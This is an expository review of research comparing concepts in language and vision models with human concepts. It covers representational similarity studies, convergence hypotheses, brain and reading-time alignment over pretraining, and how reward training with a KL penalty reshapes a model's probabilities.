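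The maps are built from models' answers, which can differ from their internal states. For Llama 3.1, whose internal numbers are public, Du and colleagues built a second map from those numbers. The two maps had a correlation of 0.55 with each other, but they matched people almost equally well (0.51 for the answers and 0.49 for the internal numbers). In Qwen2-VL, which takes images, the answers matched people much better than the internal numbers did (0.70 against 0.42), but those numbers came only from the part of the model that processes images. Maps built from answers can also vary with the task. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) used feature lists, triplets and pairwise ratings, and concluded that people's concepts have much the same structure across all three tasks, while language models' concepts do not.

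### Concepts inferred from descriptions

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of post-training by studying only base models, chiefly Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. The researchers gave the model a list of descriptions, each followed by the word it described, except for the last description, whose word the model had to supply. After "Earth's natural satellite", for example, the model should write "moon". The researchers treated the internal state from which the model produces that word as its representation of the concept.

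The model found the exact word 80 percent of the time with one example pair in the text, and 89 percent of the time with 24 pairs. To test whether it was looking up memorized definitions, the researchers added a false example that paired a description with a random string instead of the right word, then asked about that same description. When the false example was the only one, the model copied the string. As they added correct examples about other objects, it increasingly gave the right word. The other examples had evidently changed how the model handled the description, which wouldn't happen with a fixed lookup table.

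The arrangement of the concepts also stabilized as the number of examples grew. Its correlation with the arrangement from 120 examples was 0.80 with one example and 0.97 with 24, so the arrangement depended little on which examples the text contained.

It resembled the human arrangement in several ways. The researchers could use it to sort objects into human categories with 91 percent accuracy. They could also predict how people rated properties such as the speed or size of animals, and their predictions had a correlation above 0.5 with 48 of 52 sets of ratings. On the THINGS triplets, the odd one out predicted from the model's internal states matched people's choice 52 percent of the time. FastText, an older method that gives every word one fixed list of numbers, matched it 43 percent of the time. Chance was 33 percent and the best possible score was 68, so the model covered a little more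 than half the distance between them. It did worst where people had chosen by color or texture, as did GPT-3.5. Xu, Zhang and colleagues compare this with people blind from birth, who learn about color mostly by inference.

This is good evidence that pretraining on text is enough to produce much of the way people organize object concepts. But every trial prompts the model for an English word, so the method can only find concepts that have one. The trials also put the model in an unusual situation, and the researchers note that a model doesn't necessarily use these representations when it writes ordinary text.

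### Robins, penguins and typicality

Most people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Psychologists call this typicality, and a model could separate birds from furniture perfectly without representing it. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether the internal representations of more than 40 models, most of them base models, capture both category membership and typicality. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from three classic psychology studies of the 1970s.

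For the categories, they used the k-means algorithm to divide each model's representations into as many clusters as there were human categories, then scored the overlap from 0 for chance to 1 for identical groupings. They report an average score of about 0.45 for the numbers a model assigns to words before its first layer, and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. However, a table in the appendix lists scores below 0.3 for every model on those same initial numbers. The models' clusters overlap with human categories, but the degree of overlap is uncertain.

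For typicality, the researchers measured how close each item was to the name of its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this with people's typicality ratings. In the large Llama 3 model that Xu, Zhang and colleagues also studied, the correlation was about 0.15 for the initial numbers and between −0.11 and 0.05, depending on the dataset, at the layer that best separated the categories. Word2Vec, a simple word-embedding method from 2013, reached 0.35 to 0.44.

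It is more likely that the measurement missed some of what Llama 3 encodes about typical birds than that Llama 3 encodes less than Word2Vec. Xu, Zhang and colleagues could predict size and speed ratings from Llama 3's internal states, and properties like these are part of what makes a robin more typical than a penguin. Shani and colleagues put each item into a sentence such as "This is a robin." and used the representations of the item's own tokens, whereas Xu, Zhang and colleagues used the model's state when it was about to name the concept. Measuring typicality in that second kind of state would be the obvious way to settle the matter, but nobody seems to have done it.

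Shani and colleagues draw a larger conclusion, that models compress information efficiently while people keep more of its meaning. They base this on a score that adds two costs,

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta D$$

where lower is better. $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits that an item's cluster $C$ gives about which item it is: if eight items fall into two clusters of four, knowing the cluster narrows eight possibilities to four, which is one bit. $D$ is the average squared distance between an item and the center of its cluster, and $\beta$, which they set to 1, determines how much this distance counts. The models' clusters scored better than human categories in every case. But k-means works by searching for clusters with a small $D$, and people didn't form the category of furniture to minimize distances inside a language model. The clusters have an advantage built into the test, so their better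 score is weak evidence about how models and people differ.

The study's most useful result on pretraining comes from OLMo-7B, whose developers released copies saved during training. Across 57 of these copies, agreement with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, then improved slowly. The layer that matched people best shifted from layer 29 to layer 23 during training.

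### What vision models miss, and how retraining helps

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, found what looks like the opposite problem in the vision models they tested, which were good at telling categories apart but bad at capturing the broader relations between them. One of these models represented photographs of lizards as similar to photographs of plants and fruit because their textures, colors or backgrounds were alike.

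The researchers collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people, using three kinds of triplets, and scored each model by how often it agreed with the majority. The human score is how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Objects in the triplet | Models before retraining | Models after retraining | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
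| From the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Across a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Most of the conflict with Shani and colleagues comes from the two studies' different uses of "broad". Shani and colleagues asked whether birds and furniture form separate clusters. That test is closest to the last row of the table, where vision models also do well. Only Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether models represent a lizard as more like a dog than like a pineapple. Both studies found weaker agreement within categories.

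People have fairly consistent views about such distant comparisons, agreeing with the majority almost as often on objects from different categories as on objects from the same one. A measure that counts distant pairs, as RSA does, therefore captures a real feature of human concepts, at least for comparisons like these.

The researchers then retrained the vision models to correct the problem, in three steps:

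1. They took one strong vision model as a teacher and adjusted its representations to predict the THINGS choices. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a single linear transformation, so that an object's original numbers $x$ became $Wx + b$, and penalized changes that would disturb which objects were nearest neighbors. They also fitted the teacher to how uncertain people were about each triplet.
2. They used the teacher to group a much larger set of photographs, ImageNet, into clusters, and drew triplets with two images from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher supplied a probability for every possible answer. This gave them as many imitation human judgments as they wanted.
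3. They trained other vision models to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original parameters.

The largest gains came on triplets from broadly different categories, where every retrained model agreed with the majority more often than a typical person does. This is possible because the majority choice averages out individual quirks. The retrained models' uncertainty also became more like people's. On the broad triplets, the models tended to be less certain where people took longer to answer (a correlation of about 0.5, compared with less than 0.2 before retraining). Retraining also moved the models' representations of lizards closer to those of other animals.

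As the models' representations became more human-like, their performance on two kinds of image task also generally improved. When the models had to learn to classify images from one example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 tests. On a set of photographs chosen because they mislead vision models, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

For language models, the experiment suggests that a later training stage can make the arrangement of concepts more like the human one if it trains for that directly, which RLHF and RLVR don't. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two of Google's multimodal chat models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These matched human judgments about as well as the better vision models did before retraining, or slightly better, but clearly less well than the retrained ones. Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that a perfect match would be desirable, because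 human judgments contain errors and contradictions and may differ between cultures.

### Abstract and moral concepts

The THINGS objects are all things that people can photograph and already have a word for. A model that matches people on them has learned, for example, that a hammer goes with a saw, but this doesn't establish whether it groups abstract concepts such as promises, debts and insults as people do. The models' main weakness on objects, which concerns visual properties such as color and texture, may not matter for abstract concepts like justice that lack those properties.

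*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. It compares how people and models rated about 4,442 words on properties such as emotion, the senses and movement. In the study's preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were close to people's on properties unrelated to the senses or movement, and less close on those that were related. Both are chat models, and the study used only their answers, so it provides little evidence about base models or internal states. A model can also rate "betrayal" as very negative, as people do, but differ from them in what it counts as a betrayal.

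The evidence for similarity to human concepts is weaker in vision models. *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* compared over 200 pretrained networks with people and macaques on matching tasks, from judging what pictures show to recognizing relations between shapes. The more abstract the task, the more the networks' choices differed from those of adults, even though their internal representations shared structure with people's. A network's success on objects may therefore not reliably predict its success on relations.

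Moral concepts pose a further difficulty because people can agree on how they relate but not on how to apply them. People nearly always agree on whether something is a hammer, so a map of objects needs to show only what hammers resemble. But people who agree that fairness is closer to justice than to courage may still disagree about whether a particular tax is fair. An odd-one-out test on moral words would measure only agreement about how the concepts relate, and a model could pass it while applying the words to actions in ways most people would reject. A better test would use descriptions of actions and would have to compare the model with different groups of people, since an average would hide the most important disagreements.

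Studies of object concepts may also miss the effects of post-training. Raters who compare two answers often consider whether one is dishonest or harmful, but they rarely have reason to care whether the model represents a penguin as more like a chicken or a whale. If RLHF changes a model's concepts at all, it could change moral concepts a good deal while leaving object concepts almost the same.

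## Do separately trained networks converge, with each other and with people?

Base models arrange everyday objects much as people do. They may have absorbed human concepts from the human writing they were trained on. Or the world may be structured so that any good learner ends up with certain concepts, whoever produced its data. The second explanation makes bolder predictions. If it is right, networks with different designs and data should grow more alike as they improve, more pretraining should keep bringing them closer to people, and later training should not easily reverse this.

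### Two arguments for convergence

John Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay on AI alignment, divided the idea into three claims. The first is that the world allows compact summaries. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but their collisions soon scramble almost everything about where each one is and how fast it moves. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box survive, and nobody needs more than these to predict how the gas will affect things far away. If $X$ stands for the full details of the gas, $Y$ for something at a distance and $f(X)$ for the short summary, then

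$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X))$$

so knowing the position of every molecule would not improve a prediction of $Y$. For a gear in a gearbox, the summary is a single number, its angle of rotation.

Wentworth's second claim is that everyday human concepts, such as trees and cars, are summaries of this kind. The third is that a wide variety of learners will find roughly the same summaries. Any of the three claims could be false while the others are true. For example, if learners all found the same summaries but human concepts were something else, models would converge with one another but not with people.

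Wentworth offered this as a hypothesis and wrote that the tools to test it did not yet exist. Readers raised several objections in the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. One was that a learner can recover a concept from the world only if the concept depends mainly on the thing it refers to. That seems plausible for "tree", but "justice" probably also depends on human social instincts and their evolutionary history. Another reader described traditional Polynesian navigators, who cross the same ocean as Western sailors but use different concepts to do it. They imagine a reference island and track its position against the stars as they sail. They have great difficulty with bird's-eye maps, and some Western anthropologists mistook the reference island for an emergency refuge. A third objection was that even a compact summary may be too large for a mind to hold, in which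 case the mind has to drop part of it, and which part it can do without depends on its goals.

Wentworth replied that minds needn't use every natural concept. For example, people on an island near the equator have no use for snow. But he thinks natural concepts are separate from one another, with no slightly different versions of snow, so two minds that both have the concept must mean the same thing by it. If there were such versions, he argued, people couldn't learn a word from a handful of examples.

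Marti and colleagues found ten to thirty variants of common nouns among Americans, which fits poorly with this. People who learn words from each other also have very similar brains and needs, which could explain their quick learning equally well. Even if Wentworth is right about individual concepts, a model could use a different set of them than people do. Its ontology would then differ from the human one, although people could learn every concept in it.

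Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. They argued that as neural networks grow and improve, their internal representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks have different designs or one processes images and another text. The name comes from Plato's theory that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms. Images and sentences are likewise partial records of the same world.

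López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) summarize the reasoning in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, a review of brain studies. Each task a network must perform rules out some of the representations it could use. Training also favors simple solutions, especially in larger networks. Together, these effects should leave few possible representations for capable networks. By the same logic, post-training on a wide range of tasks should strengthen convergence. But the hypothesis is mainly about networks. Huh and colleagues mentioned similarity to the brain only briefly, as additional support, so extending their hypothesis to human concepts takes a further step.

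### Which items are close, and how close

Huh and colleagues' main experiment compared vision models with language models. They gave a vision model a set of pictures and a language model the text that went with each one, then tested whether pictures that were close together in the vision model had texts that were close together in the language model. The nearest neighbors overlapped more for language models that performed better. With CKA, which compares whole arrangements rather than just nearest neighbors, they found only "a very weak trend of alignment between models", as quoted in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026).

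Gröger and colleagues repeated this experiment with the shuffling correction for chance. They compared 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model on 1,024 image-text pairs from Wikipedia, using the best-matching layers of each pairing. The models' widths ranged from about 190 to about 8,200 dimensions. With 1,024 items, the formula for chance gives unrelated representations a CKA of about 0.16 at the smallest width and 0.89 at the largest, though the distortion is smaller for real activations.

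Before the correction, CKA scores rose with the language model's capability, with a correlation of 0.86. The correction reduced that correlation to 0.45, and reduced the one for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that counts only items lying close together, and found no agreement beyond chance. More capable models agree more on which items are neighbors, but not on how far apart those neighbors are. Comparing language models with video models gave a similar result, though the trend appeared only with the larger video models.

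Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs they represent as near each other. They named it after Aristotle, Plato's student, and present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. If two networks arranged all inputs identically, each input would have the same neighbors in both, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, but not the reverse. The original evidence that relied on neighbors still holds after the correction.

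You and colleagues dispute the emphasis on neighborhoods. They argue that agreement on nearest neighbors may have survived the correction because the measure ignores distances, not because it is local. In September 2026 they reran the comparison with the same 1,024 items, another 204 pairings and the same kind of correction. They also added their global measure that ignores distances, the overlap between minimum spanning trees. Every pairing had more overlap than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with the models' size. Across the pairings, it had a rank correlation of 0.97 with agreement on neighbors.

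They then made both measures stricter by counting a shared link for less when its length differed between the two models. After rescaling the distances in each model, they gave a link of length $d_X$ in one and $d_Y$ in the other the weight

$$w = e^{-\left|\log d_X - \log d_Y\right|/\tau}$$

where a smaller $\tau$ is less forgiving. The local and global scores shrank almost in step.

| $\tau$ | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Local score remaining | Global score remaining |
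|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 6% | 6% |

A stricter test gives a lower score by construction, so the decline proves little. The middle column suggests that the lengths often differ by only ten or twenty percent. It is more informative that larger models' advantage faded at both scales as the test became stricter. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, locally and globally, and much less on the distances between them.

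The two studies agree that models share neighbors but that their distances match poorly. They disagree on whether any global structure converges, and the evidence from You and colleagues on this question is weaker than it looks, because more than half of their supposedly global measure is local. The minimum spanning tree always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbor. With 1,024 items, at least 512 of the tree's 1,023 links are of this kind, which would also help explain the correlation of 0.97. In the example with two animals and two tools, the overlap of 0.67 came entirely from these local links. Counting only the long links that join separate clusters would be a better test.

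Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation of why models might share neighbors but not distances. They describe a model's representation of an item $x$ as

$$f(x) = A\,\big(z(x)\odot m(x)\big) + \eta$$

Here $z(x)$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes the item has, and $m(x)$ is how much weight the model gives each of them. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. $A$ assigns every attribute a direction inside the model, and $\eta$ is error. If the directions are nearly perpendicular and the error is small, the similarity of two items is roughly

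$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{shared attributes}} m_i(x_1)\,m_i(x_2)$$

Items that share many attributes are neighbors in every model, but their exact similarities depend on the attributes' weights, which vary between models. Suppose a penguin shares "bird" with a chicken and "lives at sea" with a whale, and the chicken and the whale each have a weight of 1 on the shared attribute. A model that gives the penguin weights of 0.8 for "bird" and 0.6 for "lives at sea" puts it closer to the chicken, while a model with those two weights swapped puts it closer to the whale. Both models use the same attributes but weight them differently, as did the two people who disagreed about the penguin.

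As evidence, Bangachev and colleagues broke down the models' representations using sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe each input with only a few active features. These features usually matched better across models than the original representations did. But the researchers assume that all models have the same list of attributes $z(x)$, and their equation doesn't include people.

### Agreement among models is not agreement with people

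Similarity doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. RSA scores are correlations, so if two models have an RSA of $r_{AB}$ with each other and the first has an RSA of $r_{AP}$ with people, the second model's RSA with people can lie anywhere in the range

$$r_{AB}\,r_{AP} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{AP}^2)}$$

If the correlation is 0.9 between two models and 0.5 between the first model and people, the correlation between the second model and people could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83. Even if the models agreed perfectly, that would show only that they were all equally similar to people, and that similarity could be very low.

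Models can have similar representations for many reasons unrelated to human concepts. Many are trained on overlapping web text, and most language models are trained to predict the next token. Bangachev and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with more similar training objectives had more similar representations. In their own experiments, language models and text-embedding models represented common words more similarly than rare ones, as would be expected if each model's errors shrank with the number of examples it had seen. If web text contains little about a topic, or the training objective rewards a distinction that people ignore, all models trained this way could organize concepts similarly to each other but differently from people.

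Separately trained networks can converge on features that people don't use, so convergence needn't lead to human concepts. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), researchers altered photographs so that the only useful information left in them was in patterns that mean nothing to people. Image classifiers trained on the altered photographs still classified ordinary ones well, and so did classifiers with a different design. This experiment doesn't show whether language models also converge on such features.

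Models can agree with people because of human-made training data rather than the structure of the world. As one reader of Wentworth's essay pointed out, a model that learns to predict the English captions of pictures has to divide up the pictures as English does. This is a serious problem for using language models as evidence of natural abstractions, since practically everything they learn from is human-made. Comparisons with vision models help because some of these models, such as MAE, learn by filling in hidden patches of images and never see a caption or label. In tests by You and colleagues, every vision model shared more neighbors with every language model than expected by chance, so some of the agreement doesn't depend on both models having read human text.

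That modestly supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, but people took the photographs and chose what to put in the frame. The agreement could also be quite crude, since two models could score above chance just by separating broad categories such as maps, portraits and buildings. Neither Gröger and colleagues nor You and colleagues compared the models' arrangements with human judgments, so their dispute over local and global convergence doesn't settle how similar the models' representations are to human concepts.

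Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a further difficulty, which they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose that an internal state usually becomes active when a dog is present, but a horse in poor light sometimes activates it too. The state might represent dogs and respond to the horse by mistake, or it might represent both dogs and badly lit horses, with no mistake. The pattern of activity is the same either way, so comparing patterns across models can't show which interpretation is right, even if the models arrange their inputs identically. Landau and Keren look for the answer in how later parts of the network use the state.

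### Whether more pretraining keeps bringing models closer

The other prediction is easier to test with people, because some developers publish copies of a model saved throughout pretraining. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, used eight Pythia base models, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared 34 copies of each, from the untrained network to the end of training at about 300 billion tokens, with five sets of brain recordings from people reading or listening to English. They looked only at the language network, a set of regions mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond strongly to language but not to music or arithmetic.

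For each copy, they selected 128 units that responded more to sentences than to strings of non-words, and fitted a regression to predict brain activity from those units. They tested the regression on stories or topics left out of the fitting, and divided the resulting correlation by a ceiling based on how well other people's brain activity predicts the same person's. Because the regression can give each unit whatever weight works best, a high score means that the model contains information about brain activity, not that it arranges sentences as the brain does.

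They had good reason not to use CKA, because it gave a trained model about the same score whether the model had processed the real sentences or random tokens, and it gave untrained models higher scores than trained ones.

The brain score stayed at its initial level for the first 128 million tokens, then rose sharply and peaked by about 8 billion, roughly 3 percent of the way through training. After that it leveled off or declined, in both small and large models. Even before training, the models scored about half as high as they eventually did, mainly because their design combines information from several words.

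The rise coincided with learning grammar. Scores on grammar tests leveled off at around 4 billion tokens and tracked the brain score much more closely than scores on tests of world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving for the rest of training. AlKhamissi and colleagues infer that the language network mainly handles the structure of language, while other parts of the brain handle what people know about the world. If so, the plateau is weak evidence about concepts, because a model could keep learning facts such as that penguins are birds, and arrange animals more and more as people do, without getting better at predicting activity in a region that deals mainly with grammar.

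AlKhamissi and colleagues also compared the brain score with how well the model predicted the next word and how well its difficulty with each word matched the time 180 people spent reading it. Early in training, all three improved together. After about 2 billion tokens the correlations faded, and in the larger models the brain score and the match with reading times became negatively correlated. The team links these changes to the point at which models become better than people at predicting the next word. Some fading is inevitable because the brain score mostly held steady, and a score that has stopped changing can't correlate strongly with anything. The negative correlation in the larger models is better evidence of a real divergence.

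Earlier studies found more benefit from scale. Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, compared 25 models and named model size and world knowledge as the main determinants of similarity to brain activity. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) applied RSA to 23 models and found that similarity to fMRI recordings increased with model size and pretraining data. But these studies compared different finished models, and models trained on different amounts of data usually differ in many other ways. Following one model through training avoids that problem. Larger models also give a regression more inputs, and when AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same number of units from each model, size no longer reliably predicted the brain score.

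López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025 and concluded that they support the Platonic hypothesis, but the studies' results are more mixed. Several found that larger models predict brain activity better. In another, the advantage of size shrank or reversed once the researchers controlled for width. In a third, a model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. Results on post-training also conflict. Aw and colleagues found that instruction tuning, a form of SFT on many kinds of task, improved the match with brain activity by 6 percent on average. One later study also found an improvement, but another found no significant benefit after controlling for model size.

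Reading times show a clearer decline. The standard way to compare them with a model uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a word $w_i$ after reading the words before it:

$$\text{surprisal}(w_i) = -\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

People read surprising words more slowly. Researchers fit one statistical model of reading times using basic properties of the words, and a second that also uses each word's surprisal under a language model. The improvement in fit measures how closely the language model's predictions match readers' expectations.

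Language models that predict text better don't always fit human reading times better, though for years it seemed they would. *Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2021) found that better models did fit better in English, but found no consistent relationship in Japanese. Oh and Schuler reported in 2023 that the fit of Pythia models to English reading times peaked after about 2 billion tokens of training and then worsened, even as the models kept getting better at predicting the text.

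Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, looked for the cause. They suspected a short period early in pretraining when some attention heads, the components that let a model use earlier tokens, become specialized. Some become induction heads, which copy patterns. If "Professor Lindqvist" has appeared once, an induction head makes "Lindqvist" more likely after the next "Professor". Other heads come to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject.

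Aoyama and Wilcox found that these heads appeared after about 2 billion training tokens in three Pythia models and after about 64 million in several very small models they trained themselves. In three of four collections of reading data, the fit peaked at about the same time as the heads appeared, so the turning point isn't always at 2 billion tokens. A model with no attention layers, which can't form such heads, showed no decline in fit.

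Aoyama and Wilcox ran two further experiments to test whether the heads cause the decline. In the first, they switched off one head at a time to see whether the fit recovered. Some heads seemed to matter, but none of the correlations remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the second, they trained small models with a penalty that discouraged the specialized heads from forming. Discouraging the grammatical heads generally gave the models a better fit at the end of training, while discouraging the copying heads had mixed effects. But the fit often still declined somewhat. Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the change alters what the model learns afterwards, but say they don't know exactly how. Their largest model had 410 million parameters, so the explanation is untested at the scale of current models.

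The most likely reason for the decline is that the models become too good at predicting the next word. Oh and Schuler found that names and uncommon nouns are more predictable to larger models than to readers. A model trained on billions of words, with exact access to the whole preceding passage, will predict a rare name that makes a person slow down. This difference in knowledge and memory doesn't require a difference in concepts, since the reader and the model may both represent Lindqvist as a professor even if only the reader slows down at the name.

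Measures more closely tied to concepts show no such peak. In the OLMo copies that Shani and colleagues tested, agreement with human categories improved quickly at first and then slowly, with no reported decline later in training. Newer base models also predict people's choices in psychology experiments better than older ones. So pretraining can make a model less like a human reader while its categories stay as similar to people's as before or become slightly more similar.

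## The argument that training on rewards creates concepts without names

Although pretraining brings a model's categories close to people's, some researchers expect training on rewards to create concepts that people have no words for. The argument has four steps:

1. Pretraining favors human distinctions, because they help a model predict what people write.
2. A reward scores only the result, whatever distinctions the model used to reach it.
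3. Training strengthens whatever raised the score. If a distinction helps, training reinforces it, whether or not it has a name.
4. With enough training, a model should therefore come to rely on some distinctions that have no name.

Suppose developers train a model to repair programs, and reward it whenever the repaired program passes its tests. Programmers have names for many kinds of fault, such as "memory leak" and "off-by-one error". But some programs whose faults have different names might fail in similar ways. A model that grouped those programs would repair more of them and earn more reward, so training would strengthen the grouping even though programmers had no word for it.

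The argument's conclusion depends on two unstated assumptions, that useful distinctions without names exist and that training finds them about as easily as it finds better uses for familiar ones. Both seem doubtful for birds and furniture, which people have long sorted and named. They are more plausible where the model gets feedback that no person ever had, such as the results of millions of test runs.

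Pretraining also favors some distinctions that people don't make. Web text includes machine-written log files. Many models also use different tokens for "tree" with and without a leading space, so they have to learn a distinction that doesn't matter to readers. An unnamed concept in a post-trained model could therefore date from pretraining, and only a comparison with the base model would show whether training on rewards created it.

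### Who believes it and who doubts it

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines conceptualize the world differently. They describe human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets and argue that people need new words for the concepts only machines have. Their example is the 37th move of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert players. AlphaGo may have recognized a general pattern in the position that no human player had thought of. They also doubt that people and machines fully share even the concepts they seem to have in common, such as sentiment or high-quality code.

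Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap to widen as models improve, though many people expect it to close. Their reasons are partly that small, meaningless changes to a prompt can still drastically change a model's response, and partly that machines are becoming better than people at some tasks. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a language model might outperform people through speed and memory alone. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies better than any person without having a new concept of multiplication.

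In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about this research, Hewitt lists reinforcement learning signals as one source of alien concepts, along with trillions of tokens of pretraining text and quirks of model design.

A version of the argument that puts more weight on rewards appears on LessWrong, a forum where people debate the risks of AI. One commenter on the post *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* imagines a model in RLVR that reasons about as well as a very clever person. Some of its attempts will be better than anything in its pretraining text, and others will be more ordinary. The commenter argues that the parts of the network that learned to predict human writing will be more active in the ordinary attempts, because the pretraining text contained many like them, so rewarding the best attempts will weaken those parts relative to newer ones. Another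 commenter agrees that RLVR creates new circuits, meaning parts of the network that do a particular job, but expects it to strengthen some human traits as well, such as diligence and focus. In this view, the new circuits mostly make the model better at the task, while its personality still comes from pretraining. Another LessWrong post, *How does reinforcement learning affect models*, asks whether a little reinforcement learning merely amplifies human-like characters while a lot of it replaces them, and at what point the change would occur.

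The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the main reason to doubt this argument in an essay on whether AI systems will have motives too alien to be safe. Pretraining comes first, so a model knows what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" before anyone rewards it for being honest or helpful. That makes these concepts more likely to structure its motives. He contrasts this with evolution, which couldn't make people care about genetic fitness itself because for most of history nobody had the concept. He also points out that researchers who look inside models often find representations they can understand, though he concedes that they may notice those more readily.

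Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, post-training mostly selects from what the model already learned from people.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Carlsmith, Marks and their colleagues mainly explain a model's motives and character, for which human text offers many examples. The argument about rewards is most convincing for skills, for which the best methods may not appear in any text. A model could have a thoroughly human concept of honesty and still classify faulty programs in a way no programmer would recognize. However, Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that current models' motives would turn out to be strange if people really understood them.

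### What the reward objective implies

The mathematics of RLHF seems at first to favor the doubters, because of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives to an answer $x$, $\pi(x)$ the probability after training, and $r(x)$ the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the objective as

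$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

The first term is the average reward. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The number $\beta$ sets how much the average reward must rise to offset a given increase in the divergence.

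This objective has an exact solution, which multiplies each old probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best solution, substitute it into the objective, which becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Training can't change the first term. The second term is never above zero and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same proof for AI agents, where $x$ is a whole sequence of steps instead of a single answer.

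Suppose a model can give three answers to a question, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Answer | Old probability | Reward | Old probability × $e^{\text{reward}}$ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.1 | 3 | 2.01 | 0.59 |

The fourth column adds up to 3.42, and dividing each entry by that total gives the new probabilities. Answer C goes from the least likely to the most likely, but A and B remain possible. This solution scores 1.23 on the full objective, compared with 0.60 for the unchanged model. Always giving answer C would score 0.70, because the penalty would subtract 2.30 from the reward of 3.

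Without the penalty, the best policy would be to give answer C every time. Korbak and his coauthors call this distribution collapse, and cite many experiments in which models trained only for reward became repetitive and less fluent. They interpret the exact solution with the penalty as Bayesian inference, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, with the starting model as the initial beliefs and the reward as the evidence. On this interpretation, RLHF revises what a model learned from human text rather than replacing it. An answer with zero probability under the starting model would still have zero probability afterward, however large its reward.

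The same formula limits what a pass-or-fail check can do. All passing answers get the same reward, so they keep their old proportions relative to one another. Suppose a model tries a familiar method in 90 percent of its attempts at a problem and a strange method in the other 10 percent. The familiar method passes half of the time, and the strange one always passes. Out of 100 attempts, 45 pass with the familiar method and 10 with the strange one. However heavily developers weight the reward, under the ideal solution the model uses the strange method in at most 10 out of 55 attempts, or 18 percent, even though that method is more reliable.

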